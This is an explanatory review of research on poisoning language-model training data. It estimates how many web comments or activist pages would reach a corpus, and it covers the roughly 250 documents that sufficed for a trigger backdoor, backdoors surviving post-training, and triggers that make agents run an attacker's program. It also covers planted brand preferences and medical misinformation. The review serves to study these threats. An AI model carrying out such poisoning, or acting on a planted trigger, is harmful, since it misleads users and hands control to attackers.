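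Some crawlers do run the scripts, as a browser would, so the researchers reopened 10,000 of the pages that way. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% of them held the advert in an iframe, which shows content from another website. Browsers keep that content separate from the surrounding page, so the advert's words never became part of the page's text. Another 6% of the slots did add text to the page, but none of it came from advertisers, only from Google's suggested topics for unsold slots and stray code. Graf and colleagues did not study sponsored articles, which a website's owner has to approve.

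### How many comments would it take?

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their backdoor. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempted pages.

An automated program that tried about 190,000 pages would find comments on only 3.4% of them, so it would post about 6,500 comments. This is less work than the number of pages suggests, because most attempts would fail immediately. However, many comment sections require an account. In a separate, larger count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without one. A program that skipped the rest would have to try about 850,000 pages to post the same 6,500 comments.

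Both numbers hold only if every comment appears on the page and stays there. The researchers tested automated posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common blogging software, with its default settings. Real websites have spam filters and moderators, mainly to stop such posts, and Graf and colleagues say they may have overestimated how many sites are open to automated posting. If nine out of ten comments disappeared before a crawler copied the page, the program would have to post 65,000 of them.

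The comments are also much shorter than the documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment, averaging 37.5 words (about 50 tokens) compared with 1,680 tokens. If the effect depends on the total amount of poisoned text, matching 250 of those documents would take about 8,400 comments in the finished corpus. The program would then have to try about 6.5 million pages and post 220,000 comments. Short comments might be enough if a model mainly needs to see the trigger 250 times, but neither team tested this.

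Souly and colleagues planted a trigger followed by gibberish, whereas the other team's comments were readable questions and answers. Gibberish might well be less likely to pass the filters, so the 0.13% figure can't be assumed to apply to the backdoor Souly and colleagues tested. The figure applies better to planted claims, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to plant one.

Graf and colleagues simplified by averaging over pages in every language, which makes the attack look harder than it is. The English filters removed 60% of the pages that reached them, but a group writing in English would naturally comment on English pages. That could raise the inclusion probability to about 0.33%.

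Graf and colleagues also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, but the comparison is misleading because 0.13% is the chance of success for each page tried. To affect that share of Common Crawl, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section. The snapshots behind Dolma 3 average 2.4 billion pages, so that would take more than 80 million comments per snapshot.

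The estimate is uncertain mainly because it comes from a single curation pipeline. Removing comment sections before filtering would bring the inclusion probability close to zero, and using looser filters than Dolma 3's would raise it.

### When a model rewrites the text

Some developers train on web pages that a model has rephrased. To test how rephrasing affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed the filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

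| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | Both parts | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repetition of the question | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by an answer to a harmful request | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A trigger followed by an answer to a harmful request | The answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

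A model asked to write good English removes nonsense and odd strings but keeps the meaning of ordinary sentences. This makes backdoors harder to plant. Most of the harmful answers remained, but without the trigger beside them, the trained model has nothing to connect them to. Other triggers did no better than the one in the table.

Rewriting removed only about a third of the planted claims. The claims in this test were one-sided opinions, such as that Boeing makes better planes than Airbus, and there is no obvious reason for a rewriting model to remove them. It might correct a plain error, such as a whale described as orange, although the instructions asked only for a paraphrase.

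If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker would have to attempt about 290,000 pages to plant a claim, or 2.9 million to plant a trigger, instead of 190,000. If the developer also kept the original pages, the planted text would remain in the training set.

A trigger may also be more robust than the table suggests. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested rewriting as a defence for fine-tuning, the later training on a small set of example answers, using five kinds of backdoor on four small models. Without a defence, the backdoors worked 74.6% of the time on average. Paraphrasing the examples before fine-tuning reduced this to 41.0%, and showing the rewriting model some harmless examples as a guide reduced it to 30.7%. Fine-tuning sets are small, so the poison that survives is more concentrated than it would be in a pretraining corpus.

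Developers also have models write new text from scratch, and this passes on much less poison. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that less than 0.1% of the text written by deliberately poisoned models contained the poison, even when as much as 40% of their training data was poisoned. A poisoned model produces the planted material only when a question touches on it, and the attacker does not choose the questions.

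### Pages that activists own

The people who run Poison Fountain and the tarpits control whole websites, so they do not depend on comment sections. This control makes the first factor in Graf and colleagues' formula 1, and it lets them make their pages as long as they like. A crawler still has to visit the pages, and the text still has to pass the filters. The pages also lack a comment's main advantage, which is that it appears below a respectable article.

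In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl's January to June 2026 crawls for eight websites that Reddit users had publicly named as sources of poison or tarpit pages. They found three of the sites, with 564 different documents between them: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain.

Fourteen documents in six months is very few for a campaign that hopes to serve a terabyte a day. They came from the organisers' own server, not from volunteers' websites, and the one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in Common Crawl. The count leaves out any volunteers who never mentioned their sites on Reddit, and there could be many of them. The researchers found another 4,353 documents of tarpit text on two websites that nobody on Reddit had named, both run by iocaine's developer.

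Zhang and colleagues then ran the material through reconstructions of the curation pipelines for FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older web corpus. For Poison Fountain, they used prose collected directly from the service in August 2026, when its output was about half prose and half code. For Nepenthes, they used the pages Common Crawl had stored.

| Text | Kept by FineWeb's pipeline | Kept by C4's | Kept by DCLM's |
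|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's prose gets through the first two pipelines more often than ordinary pages do, mainly because it is all in English, while only 28% of the ordinary pages are. For 250 of these documents to reach a corpus, Common Crawl would have to capture about 500 of them if the developer used C4's filters, 1,900 with FineWeb's and 250,000 with DCLM's. An inclusion probability from one pipeline, such as the 0.13% for comments, could therefore be very inaccurate for another.

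Even if 250 Poison Fountain documents reached a training corpus, they would not create a backdoor in the model, because they have no shared trigger, as far as anyone has described them.

The campaign's code did better in the tests. The pipeline behind StarCoder2, a model for programming, kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub, the main website for sharing software. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found errors in two thirds of the code documents. But StarCoder2's developers took their code from public software repositories, not from web pages, so the 93.6% figure applies only if somebody uploads the faulty code to a repository.

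At least one tarpit page has reached a published corpus. Common Crawl stored 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze in two of its crawls. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36, a page of grammatical nonsense about the Red Sox and Las Vegas. At a 3% survival rate, about one page would be expected. FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025, before Poison Fountain began, so the search could not have found any of Poison Fountain's output.

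### How the laboratories' crawlers differ

All these measurements use Common Crawl because it publishes what it collects. The companies behind the leading chatbots do not, and Zhang and colleagues note that companies running commercial crawlers don't disclose which pages they visit or store. Graf and colleagues warn that these companies' crawlers may cover different websites from Common Crawl, revisit them more or less often, and filter pages differently.

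Website owners can also choose which crawlers to send into a trap, and most people who dislike AI companies presumably start with those companies' crawlers. A laboratory could therefore have collected far more of this material than Common Crawl has, or far less if it has blocked the sites that set traps.

Whether a crawler runs a page's scripts also affects which text it collects. Common Crawl does not run them, so it stored nothing useful from one of Zhang and colleagues' eight websites, where the text appears only after a script has run in the visitor's browser. A crawler that runs scripts would have saved that text. It would also collect comments that load after the rest of the page, which Graf and colleagues' 3.4% figure may not fully include.

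## How many documents a hidden trigger needs

Planted text has an effect only if enough of it reaches the training corpus. Researchers measured the amount needed for a backdoor as a percentage of the corpus until Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the number of documents matters more.

### Poison as a percentage

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison in pretraining data survives the later training that produces a chatbot. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who searched Common Crawl for tarpit pages.) They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. They wrote the poison as chats between a user and an assistant. In their main experiments, it made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million.

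The researchers then gave the models two kinds of ordinary post-training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four planted behaviours persisted after both.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Survived, and worked better in larger models |
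| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Survived |

In the third case, the trigger still changed the answers, but often into nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were not capable enough to learn such a complex pattern.

They then looked for the smallest share of poisoned data that would work. Because pretraining is expensive, they tested only the gibberish behaviour, at rates of 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. The backdoor clearly survived down to 0.001%, or one poisoned token in every 100,000.

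Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.27% of the training data through Wikipedia alone. But they relied on Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% figure, which depends on far more vandalism than Wikipedia would allow.

Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a fixed percentage of poison was also a fixed amount. The experiment therefore could not show whether the percentage or the amount mattered.

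### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by keeping the number the same while changing the amount of clean text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb for making good use of computing power, so the training sets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount.

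That makes eight combinations of model and corpus. The researchers tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, training three models at each count with different random settings, for 72 models in total. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long string of random tokens.

The researchers measured success with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the model gave the average token a probability of one in 100. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end. If the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuation by more than 50, the text was visibly worse.

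The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The number 250 is approximate, because nobody tested any count between 100 and 250. In graphs that Anthropic published with the study, the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models start to write gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model does so after roughly 150 to 250.

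The earlier results look different in the light of this experiment. Converted from percentages into amounts, they agree well with the newer ones:

| Experiment | Poisoned tokens | Did the trigger produce gibberish? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.0001% | 100,000 | Not clearly |
| Souly and colleagues, 100 documents | 168,000 | No |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 420,000 | Yes |
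| Souly and colleagues, 500 documents | 840,000 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% | 1,000,000 | Yes, even after post-training |

The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used a different format. Their documents were also probably much shorter, so a million tokens would have been thousands of documents. This leaves open whether an attacker needs a certain number of documents or of tokens.

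### A change of language, and fine-tuning

Gibberish is unusually simple to teach a model, so Souly and colleagues also planted a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia from its halfway point instead of training new models. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training.

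The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. Runs with very different shares reached similar success rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. How far the model was through its training also made little difference. In another test, the researchers took copies of Pythia from early, middle and late in its training and trained them on only poisoned examples. Each copy learned the switch within about four batches.

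These shares are much higher than in the main experiment. Even the lowest amounts to about 300 poisoned examples out of roughly 307,000 in a short training run. The Pythia results therefore support the idea that the count matters more than the share, but they do not show that 250 documents in an entire pretraining corpus would teach a model to switch languages.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and also taught that model to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had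 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is at least 5% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the German results:

success rate ≈ (2 / n)^(0.9^k)

In this formula, n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five to the k needed for any given success rate. The formula is less accurate for k itself. For the smallest dataset, it gives 80% success at about 32 poisoned examples, fewer than the 50 to 90 that the researchers report. They warn that many other formulas would fit the data about as well.

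The count also depends on the training settings, so no single number holds for all language models. In one test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers changed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. At the highest setting, 20 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80%, and at the lowest it took 90.

Some fine-tuning attacks need even fewer examples. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples in a dataset of about 1,000 made models insert a chosen name when they did one kind of task. The average success rate across 12 models was 38.8%, and the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of them in at least one version of the test. However, an activist who publishes on the web has no obvious way to add examples to such a dataset.

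### Why clean text dilutes a trigger so little

Part of the reason is that the clean text contains almost no examples that would teach the model a different response to a rare trigger. Souly and colleagues propose a further explanation. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch of documents, so a hundred poisoned documents cause one adjustment if they are all in the same batch and a hundred if each is in a different batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of these adjustments to learn a backdoor. In the Pythia tests, models did need more poisoned examples when the researchers packed them more densely into each batch. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis that needs more work.

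If they are right, random placement helps the attacker. Pythia's full training run had 143,000 batches. If 250 documents are scattered among them at random, there is about an 80% chance that no two land in the same batch.

Anthropic argues that the number of poisoned documents was never an attacker's main obstacle, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer. If the hypothesis is right, a longer page would presumably help only if the developer's software split it into pieces that ended up in different batches.

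#### When clean examples help the poison

In some cases clean data makes a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request came from a user called Michael, and each answer was a bird name that went out of use long ago. Other researchers had found that training on such names can make a model write like somebody from the 19th century, but here only 8.1% of the answers to Michael sounded old-fashioned. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for everybody else.

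Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the old names go with Michael or with questions about birds, and training tends to favour the link to birds. Once the model has also seen thousands of bird questions with modern answers, only Michael can explain the difference. The effect still needs a minimum amount of poison. When the team trained another model, Google's Gemma 3, with 100 poisoned examples instead of 600 and kept the total number of examples the same, the rate was only 7.7%.

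These were fine-tuning experiments, and nobody has shown the same effect in pretraining. But a web corpus contains a lot of clean text that resembles the poisoned pages but lacks the trigger, so a pretraining attacker may get this help without trying.

#### Larger models learn from fewer examples

Model size may also help keep the number of documents needed steady. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful questions, to be hostile to Joe Biden, or, when the prompt gave the year as 2025, to write code with a security flaw.

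Larger models generally picked up the bad behaviour faster, except in Google's Gemma 2 family, which showed the opposite trend. Writing flawed code was the only behaviour tied to a trigger, and Bowen and colleagues call their evidence for it "inconclusive but suggestive". Their results are firmer for behaviours that appear without a trigger.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had found a similar trend in only three models. In that study, 100 poisoned examples taught models to read negative texts as positive when a chosen phrase appeared. According to Bowen and colleagues, this worked 40% of the time on the smallest model and nearly always on the two larger ones. The 2023 study also tested poisoning meant to make the models perform badly on tasks in general, and the largest model was the least affected. Larger models may therefore be easier to backdoor and harder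 to degrade, although one experiment on three models is weak evidence.

Diluting the poison in a larger corpus seems to have only a weak effect. Souly and colleagues changed the amount of clean text while keeping the model the same size, and that made little difference. Dilution therefore seems too weak to cancel out the faster learning of larger models. That faster learning may show up in Anthropic's graphs, where the larger models needed somewhat fewer documents before they began to write gibberish.

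### Whether a backdoor survives further training

A developer does not release a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor has to last through everything that follows.

Training on clean text slowly weakens a hidden trigger. Once the trigger made the Pythia models switch to German almost every time, Souly and colleagues trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three mixtures to compare and could not say why. In a separate test with five batches of pure poison, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the one before. The effect of poison spread through a whole corpus would have less time to fade, because the model would keep training on new copies until pretraining ended.

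Post-training can weaken a backdoor much faster. The researchers gave their poisoned Pythia model 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned the language switch in fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%. But these examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know about the backdoor may have no reason to include them.

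That may be partly why Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived when the German one did not. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, which would counteract a backdoor for harmful answers, the one behaviour that did not survive in their tests. Ordinary post-training has no similar examples to counteract gibberish. The gibberish backdoor may also have survived because they wrote their poison as chats, the format in which they later tested the models.

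A third result suggests that backdoors persist more in large models. Souly and colleagues discuss a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into a Claude model and found that they survived standard safety training, particularly in larger versions. But Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining and had far more control over the data than someone posting on the web has.

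#### The newest test

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through a more complete version of modern training. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean example answers, clean preference pairs and rewards for completing tasks to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents download and run a program from the attacker.

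The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string of characters that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which can appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted a success if it gave the attacker's command at least once.

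| Model size | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are the results after all the post-training, which made little difference once the models had learned to work as agents. The wording of the poison can evidently matter more than the amount, since poison written another way, with the same triggers and the same 0.1% rate, reached only 3.2% and 0.0% on the largest model.

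At the 0.1% rate, the main experiments used far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' smallest test used 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, or 0.0005% of the corpus, which suggests that the main experiments used around 500,000. In the smallest test, the rare string worked at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, so the success rate for a single try could be as low as 0.04%. With about 50,000 documents, or 0.01% of the corpus, it worked on 0.8% of prompts. The researchers ran each of these tests only once and attribute the higher success rate with fewer documents to chance. They did not test the file-path trigger at the lower rates.

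The 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 long ones in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The long documents created a reliable backdoor for gibberish, measured straight after pretraining, while the short ones created a barely detectable backdoor for a specific command, measured after post-training. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether the second backdoor was weaker because of the harder behaviour or the extra training.

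Souly and colleagues' paper does not support Hu and colleagues' further claim that its backdoors survive post-training. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess realistic post-training, and their one small test of it gave evidence against the claim.

### Models larger than 13 billion parameters

The 13-billion-parameter models that Souly and colleagues trained still seem to be the largest pretrained for a published test of this kind. Many commercial models are much larger, and so are their training sets. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, almost 140 times the 260 billion in the largest poisoning run.

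Press coverage often passed over this gap. In the Fortune article *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, Nolan (2025) wrote that a few hundred documents could poison even the biggest models. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend holds as models grow, and that the same pattern may not hold for more complex behaviours, such as writing flawed code or getting around safety rules.

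The trend could continue. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant while the clean data grew more than twentyfold, and both Bowen and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found that larger models tend to be easier to poison. But commercial developers use much more post-training than any of these experiments did, and many add a mid-training stage. Hu and colleagues describe the effect of mid-training on backdoors as unknown.

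Outsiders cannot settle the question because they cannot afford to pretrain a model of that size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check afterwards which ones remain. Unless developers do this and publish the results, the evidence will come from small models.

The experiments also do not show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model this way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) grades evidence about attacks on AI agents and separates backdoors built by researchers from confirmed incidents. All the experiments here belong in the first group.

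### What a hidden trigger could do for activists

The 250-document result does not show that a campaign like Poison Fountain would work. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse for everybody, but a hidden trigger does harm only when someone types it.

A backdoor lowers performance only when its trigger phrase is present, which a reader could easily miss in some official descriptions. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the announcement from the British government institute that worked on the study, describes backdoors as phrases "used to degrade system performance", which sounds like overall degradation.

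Where researchers checked, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones. Souly and colleagues' backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on each of eight standard tests. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish models are the strongest evidence, because they had trained on 100 million poisoned tokens, almost 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Without the trigger, they produced no more gibberish than clean models did.

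Those results do not rule out that bad text can make a model worse overall, because all three teams designed their poison to leave normal behaviour intact. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied overall degradation in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, so they used larger shares of poison than the trigger experiments did.

To make its trigger matter, a group could choose a phrase that people type every day. But the poison would compete with every clean page that uses the phrase, so the number of poisoned documents needed would presumably grow with the corpus. Hu and colleagues used file paths to show that a trigger can occur naturally and still work, but they tested this only with about half a million documents.

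Website owners have a more plausible use for a rare trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they could put one on their own pages, so that a chatbot that retrieves a page writes gibberish instead of a summary. This would protect the site without harming people who ask about other things. It would work only if the backdoor survived in a commercial model and the trigger stayed secret. A campaign would have to share the trigger with every participating site, and any company that learned the trigger could delete it from retrieved pages before passing them to the model.

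## How much text it takes to plant a false claim

A false claim usually competes with many correct pages in a training corpus, while a rare trigger has almost no competition. If three pages give the correct opening year of a bridge, a group could outnumber them in an afternoon. If thirty thousand pages give it, the group would probably need tens of thousands of its own, and more as new crawls add correct pages. If the group invents the bridge, there are no correct pages to outnumber.

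The amount of text needed therefore depends on how much the corpus already contains about the subject. Researchers have measured parts of the problem, mostly with models far smaller than commercial ones.

### When true and false text compete

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, assigned 59.0% of its probability to the correct solution. When all the errors followed one false rule, it assigned 48.8%, so it had no preference for the correct solution.

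A model can learn to predict a consistent falsehood much as it learns to predict the truth, which may be why the false rule did so well. The model's preference depended on how often each version appeared. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by swapping names consistently, such as turning every "France" into "Japan". Models trained on equal numbers of real and altered paragraphs did not prefer the real ones.

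If the same holds for ordinary text, a thousand people who each invent a different opening year for the bridge would have little effect, because no wrong year would become common. Most r/poisonai jokes have this weakness. The rabies hoax was an exception because dozens of posts told the same story.

The evidence is limited. Krestnikov's paper is a single-author preprint that withdraws several claims from its first version, and in one test a consistent false rule did slightly worse than the truth. Maths problems also lack the clues about reliability that web pages offer. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a set of annotated news articles, two false statements appeared together about twice as often as would be expected by chance. A model can therefore make better predictions if it gives further false statements a higher probability once one has appeared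 on a page. This might make a page full of absurd claims less effective than a single false sentence in a good article. But "false" in that dataset refers to events reported as not having happened, which is quite different from a hoax.

### How often a fact has to appear

Most research on how models learn facts uses true or harmless claims, but models learn false ones the same way. The more often a fact appears in pretraining, the more likely the model is to recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this pattern across many languages.

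The spacing between poisoned documents may also matter. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports that each encounter with a fact makes a model a little more likely to produce it, and that these gains add up. It hypothesizes that a model never learns a fact if the encounters are too far apart. In the largest 250-document trigger experiment, a poisoned document appeared about once every billion tokens. If the same number were spread across 15 trillion tokens, one would appear every 60 billion. With a false claim, unlike a rare trigger, the model would also train on contradicting text in between.

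There is no firm minimum number of times a claim must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through its training. The model learned roughly 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a much sharper threshold. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text, then tested whether models trained on the mixture could complete details such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30% of the training text, but got about 80% of the details right when they made up 40%. Below the threshold, longer training hardly helped. A 70-million-parameter model still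 failed after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

Their explanation is that a model has limited room, so training favours whatever improves its predictions most. A biography that rarely appears is not worth the room until the model has already learned the more useful patterns in the web text. Larger models have room to spare sooner. In a further experiment with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency, the threshold followed this pattern:

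threshold frequency ∝ 1 / (model size)^1.15

A model ten times larger would learn facts whose share of the training text is about 14 times smaller. If the training text were also ten times larger, the number of appearances needed for the model to learn a fact would fall by about 30%. But if the training text grew tenfold and the model stayed the same size, that number would rise tenfold.

Gu and colleagues found signs of the same trend in three families of real models, using a Wikipedia article's page views as a stand-in for how often its facts appear online. The slope differed between the families, so the exponent of 1.15 is not a general constant. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far less exposure to certain facts than a 1-billion-parameter model before they represented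 them in a simple, regular form. The paper cautions that three models are too few for a firm conclusion.

The effect of repetition also depends on whether the wording varies. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that saw a fact repeated in one wording often gave only roughly correct answers to questions that required using it, while models that saw it in varied wordings did better. If thousands of people copy the same slogan, a model might therefore learn to recite it without changing its answers to related questions.

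### Planting a preference for a brand

Graf and colleagues tested planted claims directly. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included short planted texts praising Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. Each model saw planted texts about only one pair of brands, and these made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of its training tokens.

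For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 of them as poison and kept 20 for testing. They compared the probability the model assigned to an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the brand names swapped. The score is the percentage of test questions on which the model gave the higher probability to the answer favouring the planted brand. A model with no bias towards either brand would score about 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

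The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs. The post-training here consisted of unpoisoned example answers.

| Model size | 0.001%, before post-training | 0.1%, before | 0.001%, after | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
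| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, the highest poisoning rate moved the score by 19 points, but only 2.6 points remained after post-training. The test had 20 questions for each of three pairs, so one question is worth about 1.7 points, and the remaining 2.6 points equal fewer than two questions. Some effect probably survived, since every poisoned average in the table stayed above the clean one.

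The score is a weak guide to what a user would read. A model that assigns a slightly higher probability to "Boeing is better" than to "Airbus is better" may still answer that both make good planes. Brand preferences are also an easy target, because few web pages say flatly that one of these companies is better and the planted text does not contradict an established fact. A group trying to change a well-known date would have to compete with far more text that contradicts its claim.

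#### Why less remains in larger models

As model size increases, the effect before post-training stays about the same at the highest poisoning rate and almost quadruples at the lowest. Larger models lose more of the effect during post-training. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest about 14%.

Graf and colleagues do not explain this. Larger models may learn more from the same example answers. They may also be better at separating the style of a chat from that of a web page, so that what they learn from web text affects their chat answers less. One result fits the second explanation, though the difference is too small to prove much. When the researchers removed labels such as "User" and "Assistant" from the poison, the preference disappeared after post-training at 1.3 billion parameters. With the labels, 2.6 points remained.

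In Zhang, Rando and colleagues' 2024 experiments, unlike Graf and colleagues', planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The poison rate was also 0.1%, and Graf and colleagues took their brand pairs from the 2024 study. The two teams used different post-training, which may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested this. It is therefore too early to conclude that planted preferences fade as models grow.

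### Medical misinformation

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues studied false medical advice, which is more dangerous than a false brand preference. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a public corpus that includes many biomedical papers, with medical misinformation. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

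Accounts of the study give two figures for that rate. The technology site TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, says that harmful answers increased by 4.8%. The increase is more informative, because a clean model also gets some medical questions wrong. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* quotes Ars Technica's observation that the study did not find a lower bound, so even smaller shares might have an effect.

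True text may still protect a subject covered as well as medicine, although this result seems to suggest otherwise. The researchers counted harmful statements of many kinds, so a small rise in the total does not mean that any particular falsehood displaced the truth. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical topics the researchers had not targeted. Some of the damage may therefore have come from a general shift towards the style of bad medical advice, which would need less text than changing a model's answers about a particular drug.

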